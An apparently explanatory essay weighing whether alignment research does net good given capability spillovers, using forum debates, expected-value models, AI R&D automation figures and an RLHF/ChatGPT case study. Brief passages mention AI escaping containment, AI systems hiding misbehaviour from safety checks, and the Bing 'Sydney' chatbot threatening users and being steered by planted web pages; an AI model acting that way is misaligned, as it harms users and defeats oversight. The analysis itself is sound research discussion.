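# Can we know whether alignment research helps or harms, given that it also advances AI capabilities?

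## What the question asks

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it began as a response to the fear that very capable systems with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, more profitable or easier to release. People who think fast progress in AI is dangerous therefore have to ask whether the work does more good than harm, and whether anyone could find out.

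Suppose a researcher has a method that makes language models follow instructions more reliably. A model trained with it is less likely to delete a file that its user wanted to keep. It is also a better programming assistant, and AI companies use programming assistants to build their next models. She can drop the method, develop it and share it with a few colleagues, or publish it. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* reproduces advice to interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the most capable models. It also reproduces a suggestion from Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the group Convergence Analysis to move to topics with no use in building stronger AI. Neither suggestion easily settles her choice, because her topic is getting models to do what people ask, which is also what customers pay for.

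### The terms

Broadly defined, alignment research includes training methods, interpretability and evaluations. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model works internally. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some writers use "alignment" more narrowly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) reserves the word for work on hazards inside the model, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, and treats monitoring models as a separate branch of safety research. The broad sense is more useful for this question because work in any of these branches can make AI more capable.

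A capability spillover is an advance in what AI systems can do, or in how fast developers build them, that results from safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a "capabilities externality" and explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both have the better score, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is more capable overall. B is clearly an improvement in safety. C is harder to judge because general capability can help or harm. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter summary from an AI safety textbook, notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers and might also become better at deceiving people. A spillover is therefore not harmful by definition, and whether it does harm, and how much, is a separate question.

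The sign of an action is whether its total effect is positive or negative. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a project, so people nearly always argue about the sign of its expected effect, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project can have a positive expected effect and still turn out badly.

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the researcher publishes a method in March, and a company's own team would have found it in August. Her counterfactual effect is five months of earlier use, not everything anyone ever does with the method. This reasoning discounts both the harm and the good she might do. It also comes up in actual disputes. The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns against making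 models better at the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, because AI development needs them too. A researcher who replies to the post is not very worried about spillovers to general ability, since companies already push so hard on it that an outsider adds little. He is more worried about abilities that would help an AI take over and that nobody else is trying to train, such as skill at finding flaws in the arrangements meant to contain it, because an outsider's contribution could make a large difference there.

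### Four routes from safety work to faster AI

Alignment research advances capabilities most directly by producing better training methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of human feedback. They argue that training a model on people's preferences over summaries, answers and computer code tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. How much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hastened the arrival of chatbots is disputed. Such methods may now contribute more to capabilities than they used to. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Developers apply RLHF at that stage too, so a technique developed there for safety is readily available for other uses.

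Alignment research can also advance capabilities by improving our understanding of models. An engineer who can see why a model gets a class of problems wrong can fix the fault or design the next model to avoid it. Interpretability research aims to produce this kind of knowledge. The same account of how a model works could help people detect deception or cut the cost of training.

Safety work can also give developers a target in the form of a benchmark, a public test with a common score. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good benchmarks make a research goal concrete and "spur large community research efforts". They recommend benchmarks for this reason, and the advice is sound when the score measures honesty and little else. But *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that many measures of safety are closely tied to general capability, so a developer can train a larger model, see its safety score rise,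 and advertise the result as progress on safety. A safety benchmark can therefore give developers another reason to build more capable AI.

Finally, safety work can remove an obstacle to release. A company has a reason to hold a model back, or sell less of it, if the company or its customers do not trust the model to behave. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that doubts about reliability and security are a main reason why organisations hesitate to use AI agents, which act on their own as well as producing text. Research that removes those doubts therefore both helps innovation and protects people. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices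 to develop biological weapons. We cannot tell from the releases alone whether the companies would have held those models back without the safeguards, so we cannot tell how much the safeguards sped up release.

A single piece of work can speed AI up by several routes at once. The instruction-following method improves training and also makes a product easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for larger models. Some safety work slows AI down. An evaluation that uncovers a dangerous ability may delay a release by months, and a safeguard that uses computing power leaves less for everything else. So even answering the narrow question of whether a project speeds AI up may require adding up effects that work in different directions.

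### Catastrophe risk and the value of the future

"Does alignment research do more good than harm?" can mean two things. One is whether the research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The other is whether it makes the whole future better from an impartial standpoint, one that counts everybody's interests equally, wherever and whenever they live. People often confuse the two, understandably, because preventing a catastrophe looks like the clearest case of making the future better.

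The question about catastrophe is hard even by itself, partly because there is more than one kind of catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task. He argues that the basic danger is the power such systems would give to whoever uses them, for instance to design a virus, and that loss of control is only one form of this danger. If he is right, a method that makes AI systems obedient could lower the chance that they escape control but also bring forward the day when an obedient system helps someone kill a great many people. The net effect on the probability of catastrophe combines both effects, so a researcher who looks only at loss of control would miss the second.

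Suppose, though, that someone had the answer, and that a project did lower the probability of catastrophe. Its effect on the value of the future would still be open. A simple model from the research organisation Forethought makes it plain why. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* approximates the expected value of the long-run future as a product:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for "surviving", is the probability that the world avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so their product, the expected value of the future, is 0.08. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise that to 0.10, as would raising F from 0.1 to 0.125.

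Suppose an alignment project raises S from 0.80 to 0.81, which would be a huge achievement for one project. The future improves only if F stays above 0.08 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.0988. If the project also lowered F from 0.1 to 0.098, the product would fall from 0.08 to about 0.0794. The project would then have reduced the risk of catastrophe but made the future worse in expectation.

Alignment research could plausibly affect F. An AI system that reliably does what its owners intend will do so for bad owners as well as good ones, and might help a small group take and keep power. Forethought lists reducing the risk of concentrated power among the promising ways to raise F, along with giving advanced AI good values beyond a willingness to accept correction. Alignment research might help with those values and so raise F. The model doesn't determine whether alignment research raises or lowers F, but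 it does imply that we can't tell whether the research helps or harms from its effect on S alone.

The two questions differ in other ways. Forethought assumes that F is positive, but if the surviving future would contain more misery than good, a higher chance of survival would make things worse. The value of averting a catastrophe also depends on which worlds are likely to face one. In one of Forethought's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The expected F across the two is 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9% of the best. Extinction on Earth also need not leave the universe empty. Forethought estimates an about even chance that alien civilisations would settle our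 region of space if no intelligent life from Earth did. The numbers in these models are guesses and too uncertain to rely on, but the models' structure is harder to dismiss.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) says the difficulty lies both in comparing how good various states of the world are and in judging how well a given action steers towards one state and away from another. Knowing whether a project lowers the risk of catastrophe requires only the judgement about steering, but knowing whether it improves the whole future requires both. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to stay alive can reasonably ask only about catastrophe, while an impartial altruist who thinks that most of what matters lies in the far future must also ask whether the project improves the whole future.

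### One project, one area, the whole field

Whether the work helps or harms can also depend on how much of it is being judged. A single project, an area such as interpretability, and the entire field of alignment research each need to be compared with a different alternative. For the researcher with her method, the alternative is whatever she would do with her time instead, while everyone else carries on. For the field, it is a world in which nobody ever did such work for the sake of safety. Companies in that world would still have wanted models that follow instructions, and would presumably have done part of the research themselves. Few people ever face a choice about the whole field, and even a correct judgment of it would not settle whether the researcher should publish.

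We also cannot tell whether a research area helps or harms overall by judging its projects separately and adding up the results, because projects interact. Suppose a company will release a model as soon as it has one working safeguard, but the model is safe only with two. The first safeguard raises the risk because it leads the company to release a dangerous model. The second lowers the risk by making the model safe. If the safeguards had arrived in the opposite order, their effects would have been swapped, even though the research behind each was the same.

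Public arguments move between these levels, sometimes without saying so. Nielsen is describing a large part of the field when he says much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* is about one family of projects. It argues that they take on unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but does not profess confidence that their expected effect is negative. A researcher could accept that a project is worse than the alternatives while rejecting the claim that it is worse than nothing.

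### The main positions

One view is that alignment research is mostly good because its safety benefits outweigh its effect on the speed of AI development. Another is that it is harmful unless governments regulate AI. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of catastrophe) argues that without enforcement, only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, and reckless ones will pull ahead. A third view is that we can't determine whether alignment research helps or harms. DiGiovanni argues that we are in the condition philosophers call cluelessness, in which we understand the total consequences of any action too coarsely to justify preferring it to another on impartial grounds.

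These views conflict less than they seem to. The harm described in the post on "p doom" comes from safeguards that slow careful companies down, so even research with no capability spillover could do more harm than good. The post differs from the optimists on the probability of catastrophe, while DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns total consequences. He allows that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide what people do. Someone could be convinced that the instruction-following method makes a catastrophe less likely and still agree with him that nobody can say whether publishing it makes the future as a whole better.

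## Weighing a speed-up against a safety gain

Even someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe has to weigh the safety a project adds against the time lost because it speeds up AI. A comment under the forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* offers a simple way to measure both on the same scale. The post argues that people who think advanced AI poses a serious risk need an overwhelming case before they speed it up, even if others would soon make the same advance. The commenter also wants slower progress, but thinks capability spillovers are usually too small to determine which safety projects to choose.

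### The estimate

The commenter uses three inputs:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing disasters on the scale of human extinction) as a fraction of all AI researchers. The guess is 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one counts.
- B is how much those researchers advance capabilities if they ignore spillovers when choosing projects, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
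- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

The harm from spillovers, relative to the benefit of the safety work, is then:

harm ÷ benefit ≈ A × B × C

One month's work by the whole safety field shows why the inputs multiply. It produces one month of safety research, a benefit of 1. If the field makes up a tenth of AI researchers and advances capabilities a tenth as much as it would if it tried to, it also brings capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months. If a month of faster capabilities is ten times as bad as a month of safety research is good, the harm is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the benefit.

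| A | B | C | Harm ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 30 | 3 |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 10 |

According to the commenter, most of the disagreement is about B. Many people in the safety community seem to put it near 100%, and nearer 1,000% for the alignment work they consider good. If B is 100%, the harm equals the benefit, but if C is also 30, the harm is three times the benefit.

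The commenter thinks further corrections mostly favour safety work. Research is perhaps less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, and the rest includes more computing power, experience with products and a growing pool of trained people. That cuts the ratio from 0.1 to about 0.03, and the commenter's own final figure is about 0.01. The commenter also guesses that if researchers avoided 30% of possible safety topics as too risky, they would lose at least two to four times as much as if they did 30% less of everything, because they would crowd into the remaining topics. The upper figure cannot be literal, since four times 30% is more than the field's whole output, but crowding would still reduce what researchers achieve.

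All these numbers are guesses, but the formula is useful for showing how large a spillover would have to be before it mattered. If A is 10% and C is 10, safety researchers would have to advance capabilities as fast as people who do nothing else. If A is 1%, they would have to advance them ten times as fast.

### What an average leaves out

An average B of 10% could describe a hundred projects that each have a B near that figure. It could also describe 99 projects with no spillover and one that advances capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work. In both cases the field does a tenth as much harm as good. In the second case, though, the one project does ten times as much harm as good (0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10), assuming its safety benefit is typical, and dropping it would remove all the harm and only 1% of the benefit. So a low average does not show that spillovers are irrelevant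 to choosing projects. Their relevance depends on whether anyone can recognise the rare harmful project in advance.

Some critics think such projects are not so rare, because people who worry about advanced AI have thought unusually hard about how it might work. Their leading example is training on human feedback. Defenders of a low B answer that clever ideas have mattered less to AI than money spent on larger models, and that the field gets plenty of clever ideas from elsewhere. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano, an early developer of the human feedback method, who adds that safety researchers are few, that they are not trying to accelerate anything, and that the field is already crowded.

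These seem good reasons to expect a low average, but they reveal little about the extremes. People can disagree widely even about a known case. According to the post, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon learned that language models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning, some years before the wider field did. The post claims that the delay "drastically slowed down progress". A commenter puts its effect at almost zero, because the trick became useful only once models were large enough and because the laboratories had often discussed it. If people cannot agree within a factor of a hundred about the effect of a past delay, an estimate of B across hundreds of unfinished projects deserves little confidence.

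The same discussion separates spillovers from deliberate acceleration, in which people who care about safety build more capable AI to gain influence or to study the risks sooner. One commenter is much more concerned about this than about spillovers from safety work. The formula doesn't cover deliberate acceleration, because B describes people who are not trying to advance capabilities, so a company that does both safety work and deliberate acceleration can't use a low B to defend all of its work.

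### Whether early advances compound

The post also argues that a small spillover early on might have large effects later, because progress often follows a curve that looks exponential for a long time. Other commenters reply that this misreads exponential growth. If capability at time t is P₀eᵏᵗ, where k is the growth rate, then multiplying it by m at any moment brings every later milestone forward by ln(m) ÷ k. If capability doubles every year, a project that raises it by 1% brings a dangerous system about five days closer, however early the project comes. The time saved is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. This holds for other growth curves too, as long as the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached.

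The objection does hold if a project changes the growth rate, k, itself. A permanent 1% rise in k brings the danger point forward by about 36 days if it starts ten years before that point, and by less than four days if it starts one year before. A similar hypothetical case in the post is a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows at 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. It is uncertain whether a safety result could attract investment like this, but the possibility is a reason to worry more about work that draws money and attention to AI than about work that merely improves a model once.

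### The value of a month

When dangerous systems arrive a month sooner, the world loses a month of safety research and a month of every other kind of preparation, so the commenter set C well above 1. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, C is 10. The commenter thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little useful preparation, and expected it to rise as more of the world adapted to AI.

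C also depends on how good the safety research is. If a month of it achieves almost nothing, even a tiny spillover into capabilities outweighs the benefit. The commenter suspects that many critics believe the research achieves this little, and that they would do better to say so than to argue about whether it does net harm.

Some safety work may take years no matter how much money is spent on it. Nate Soares argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that alignment research is largely serial, with each step having to wait for the one before, while capabilities research is easier to divide among many people. Suppose a safety problem takes six steps of a year each, and dangerous systems are seven years away. Six teams could not solve the problem in one year. If spillovers then bring the systems forward by 18 months, the solution comes six months too late, even if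 the field has produced many other results by then.

This matters more for new recruits than for the field as a whole. The formula counts a month of safety research for every month the field works, which is fair even when the work is serial. But an extra person on a serial problem barely speeds up the answer and can still produce spillovers, so the ratio for that person may be far worse than the average. The commenter rejects the premise, saying Soares offers no real evidence for it. Both kinds of work probably exist. Testing a model on ten thousand prompts is easy to divide among many people, but working out what to test for may not be.

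### The overhang argument

An overhang is a gap between what existing methods and hardware could do and what people have made them do so far. If researchers hold back an improvement, the gap grows, and someone may later close it quickly. Christiano argues from this that avoiding human feedback training would slow progress at first but make later change faster and more abrupt. By the same reasoning, speeding up progress now would make it somewhat slower later.

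One commenter under the post puts numbers on the idea. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems only half a year closer, because building computers, training people and developing products all take time of their own. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If r is the share of lost time that returns, and v is how many times more valuable later time is than present time, then for each year of speed-up:

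net loss = 1 − r × v

If r is 0.5, the loss is zero when v is 2 and a quarter of a year when v is 1.5. In the second case, a C of 10 that ignored the returning time would shrink to 2.5. If v is 3, there is a gain instead of a loss, so C is negative and a spillover counts in a project's favour. The overhang argument can therefore reverse the sign of a spillover, and the original estimate doesn't allow for that.

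The result depends heavily on v. The same commenter thinks later time is more valuable because society responds to risks as they become immediate and because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. They guess that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. They also judge that faster AI progress went from good to bad at around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful, though less than it looked. Naively setting v to 10 in the formula would instead make faster progress in 2023 a great benefit (0.5 × 10 = 5, against a loss of 1). The commenter's guess and judgment are consistent only if the returning months are on average worth much less than the very last ones. The commenter concedes a fair chance of deciding in hindsight that faster progress in 2023 had helped.

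There are also doubts about r. The post argues that closing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Another commenter describes the ideal case, in which advanced AI is certain to arrive in X years and pressing a button delivers half of the remaining progress at once, followed by a complete halt for X/2 years. Pressing it would leave the arrival date unchanged and give everyone longer with the more capable systems. In reality, an impressive new system attracts investment and gives rivals ideas, so the halt is not guaranteed. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, took a preliminary look at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance did not seem to change the proportional rate of progress afterwards. If that holds for AI, r is close to zero and the overhang argument fails. But the dataset was small and probably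 incomplete, and the researcher claims no statistical rigour for the analysis, so it is only weak evidence against the overhang argument.

### When AI does the research

Those figures come from a time when people did nearly all AI research. The most direct evidence of how much has changed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice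 as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The assessment is thus itself an example of safety work that its developer thought could advance capabilities elsewhere, and the redactions meant to prevent this also limited what the public could learn.

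Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of the research work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew up a list of research tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records, and Claude studied how each kind of task was done and graded how automated it was. The grades could well be wrong, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

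Automation makes A hard to define, because a count of researchers no longer measures research effort when AI agents do much of the work. Suppose safety teams are 10% of a company's staff but direct only 2% of its AI labour. As the agents take over more of the work, A moves from 10% towards 2%. The ratio of harm to benefit would then improve merely because safety research was getting a smaller share of the total effort.

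B may go up, because alignment work that makes AI agents more reliable now also speeds up the building of the next model. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If progress is now twice as fast, half of the current pace is acceleration, and if AI accounts for 80% of that half, it supplies two-fifths of current progress. If alignment work then made the agents 5% more productive and their contribution grew in proportion, capabilities would advance 2% faster, or an extra 0.02 months for every month. That is twice the spillover from the whole alignment field in the commenter's main case. The 5% is invented, however, and other bottlenecks could shrink the effect.

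As for C, institutions are unlikely to speed up along with the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that understanding a new technology's effects and responding to them already takes years, although rapid progress might also spur governments to act. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow its improvement of capabilities so that safety measures can catch up. He evidently thinks a month is worth a good deal, although his own company has been speeding up.

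Faster research also weakens the overhang argument, which depends on a later period in which the lost time can be regained. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The acceleration may well not compound, but the nearer superintelligence is, the less time there is to recover, and the more likely it is that we are already in the valuable late months. That would increase both the harm of losing time and the value of safety research done now.

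### Whether safety research keeps up

The estimate would still be useful if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally. But if capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, each step in capabilities comes with three-quarters as much safety research as before. The safety field would have to grow by a third to restore the old balance.

AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, where a score shows whether an attempt has worked and AI agents can try thousands of variations. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. A safety team whose agents write code four times as fast does not make progress four times as fast if people still have to judge whether an apparent improvement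 is genuine. For capabilities research, however, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

Automation also helps safety research in ways that have no close parallel elsewhere. AI agents leave extensive logs of their work, and Chan and colleagues note that a company can monitor the agents continuously, which people would not accept. Automated researchers can run in parallel and work much faster than people, so they might shorten some of the serial work that Soares thought nobody could speed up. Experiments that take months to run and decisions that need public consent would remain slow.

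Direct evidence is scarce. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI had raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. The division of computing power between safety and other work might have served as a rough substitute. METR planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Anthropic's own figures cover one week in July. According to IT之家, the company cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so its share does not measure the effort put into it.

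Chan and colleagues propose more direct tests. Companies could track how quickly AI improves at safety research tasks and at capabilities research tasks, although most existing tests cover software engineering, which both kinds of research rely on. An easier method is to ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work, then compare answers from safety teams with those from teams that train new models. People can misjudge their own productivity, but if both groups do so to a similar degree, the comparison would still show which kind of research was gaining more.

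## Human feedback training and the rise of chatbots

Researchers worried about misaligned AI adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, and OpenAI used it to train the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. RLHF is the critics' favourite example, and its long commercial record makes it a good test of whether anyone can tell, even afterwards, if a project helped or harmed.

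### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. In a video game the reward can simply be the points, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A crude formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and they linked this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices, in three steps:

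1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores highly with the reward model. The new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. The method assumes that the person's choice depends on the two scores like this:

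P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

People only had to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a reward model only estimates what people like, so a system may find behaviour that scores well even though people don't like it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

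"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites a long line of earlier work on learning from preferences and says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Its contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Moving the method to language models took several years. Christiano recalls an unpromising prototype in 2017, and a team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving completed its first project on language models in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published the best-known result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. It had learned a great deal from that text but often failed to do what users asked.

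About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these examples, a method called supervised learning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty for straying too far from the supervised version made the reward model harder to exploit. The researchers named the resulting models InstructGPT.

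The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their method improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger.

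That was good news for both safety and business. A reaction from the period, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks". But the safety gains had limits. During training, the researchers put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the models usually followed harmful instructions. When told to produce toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text that was more toxic than GPT-3's.

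The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call a loss of capability caused by making a model better behaved an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They wanted the tax to be low because developers might otherwise prefer more capable but less aligned models.

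OpenAI then applied the same general approach to a stronger model and released it as ChatGPT, a free chatbot. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Microsoft and Google were soon competing to put chatbots into their search engines.

### How large the gain was

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out a common scale for improvements of this kind. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score after someone applies a new technique. Without the technique, it would have needed a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score. Then:

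compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's supervised step was worth more than a 30-fold increase in computing for following instructions, and the reinforcement learning step more than a further 130-fold. The combined gain is more than 3,900-fold. They call this measure overly optimistic because it rests on the contractors' preferences, which the training optimised. The gain was above 130-fold on three tests of truthfulness and summarising, and there was no gain on many others.

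These uneven results suggest that RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 could already answer questions about computer code if the user prompted it carefully. Christiano defends the method on similar grounds, arguing that it does little for the abilities that make AI dangerous and speeds up progress mainly by making AI more useful, which attracts money. A long argument followed about how much money RLHF attracted and how much it sped up progress.

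### Days, weeks or months

In 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged it. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster in those years, and so had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. This estimate is larger because it covers a product that depended on many people's work and on OpenAI's decision to launch it.

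Habryka thought that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200–500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size.

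He guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He gave no derivation, but one possible calculation gives similar figures. If 1% more money produces 0.3% more progress, then 2–5% more money gains between two and five and a half days a year, or roughly one to two weeks over three years.

Habryka himself estimated 8–16 weeks. He argued that the money ChatGPT attracted was unusually focused on general AI and therefore sped it up perhaps three to five times as much as other AI spending. That would turn one to two weeks into three to ten weeks. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He was especially worried about Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories and more able to obstruct regulation. Another participant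 replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and that startling products might increase public support for regulation.

The $10 billion was a rough guess. Habryka supposed that AI investment varies by about half from year to year and that new products account for half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. To have a $10 billion effect, ChatGPT would have to explain 8–20% of the products' share. Christiano objected that if one gave this much credit to every important event, such as the release of GPT-3 or Google's early caution about large models, the total would far exceed the actual variation. He later partly answered his own objection by pointing out that independent effects sometimes cancel out, so one should add their squares. A hundred independent events worth $10 billion each would produce a typical variation of only $100 billion (the square root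 of 100 × 10²). An effect of $10 billion is therefore not absurd, though nobody has shown that it happened.

By the end, the two men's estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of perhaps four to eight, which is not much for guesses of this kind. But neither estimated how many weeks of safety progress RLHF had produced, so even agreement about the speed-up would not have settled whether the work did more good than harm.

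### Whether supervised training would have done as well

RLHF deserves little blame for ChatGPT if OpenAI could have built an equally successful chatbot without it. Christiano believed that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed, mainly because he thought a chatbot trained that way would be much harder to control, and in particular harder to stop from saying things that would embarrass its owner.

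OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on responses that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano judged the difference between the two models to be real but modest. The comparison is rough because OpenAI might also have changed the training data. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so if the two were equally good, that would mean the reinforcement learning step was unnecessary, but not that human feedback was.

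InstructGPT can be compared more directly with its purely supervised version. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a clear advantage, although the test again measured human preference, which reinforcement learning had trained the model to satisfy.

Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was what the next-best method produced, and it was "economically unviable". Other participants thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to influence it by planting pages there.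 So Sydney is weak evidence about what careful supervised training could have achieved.

One commenter suggested that the two methods might be about equally good at producing good answers, but that RLHF was better at preventing bad ones. That seems plausible, and it would explain why the models looked so similar in ordinary comparisons. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the chatbot's worst answers, so even a modest average improvement could matter a great deal commercially.

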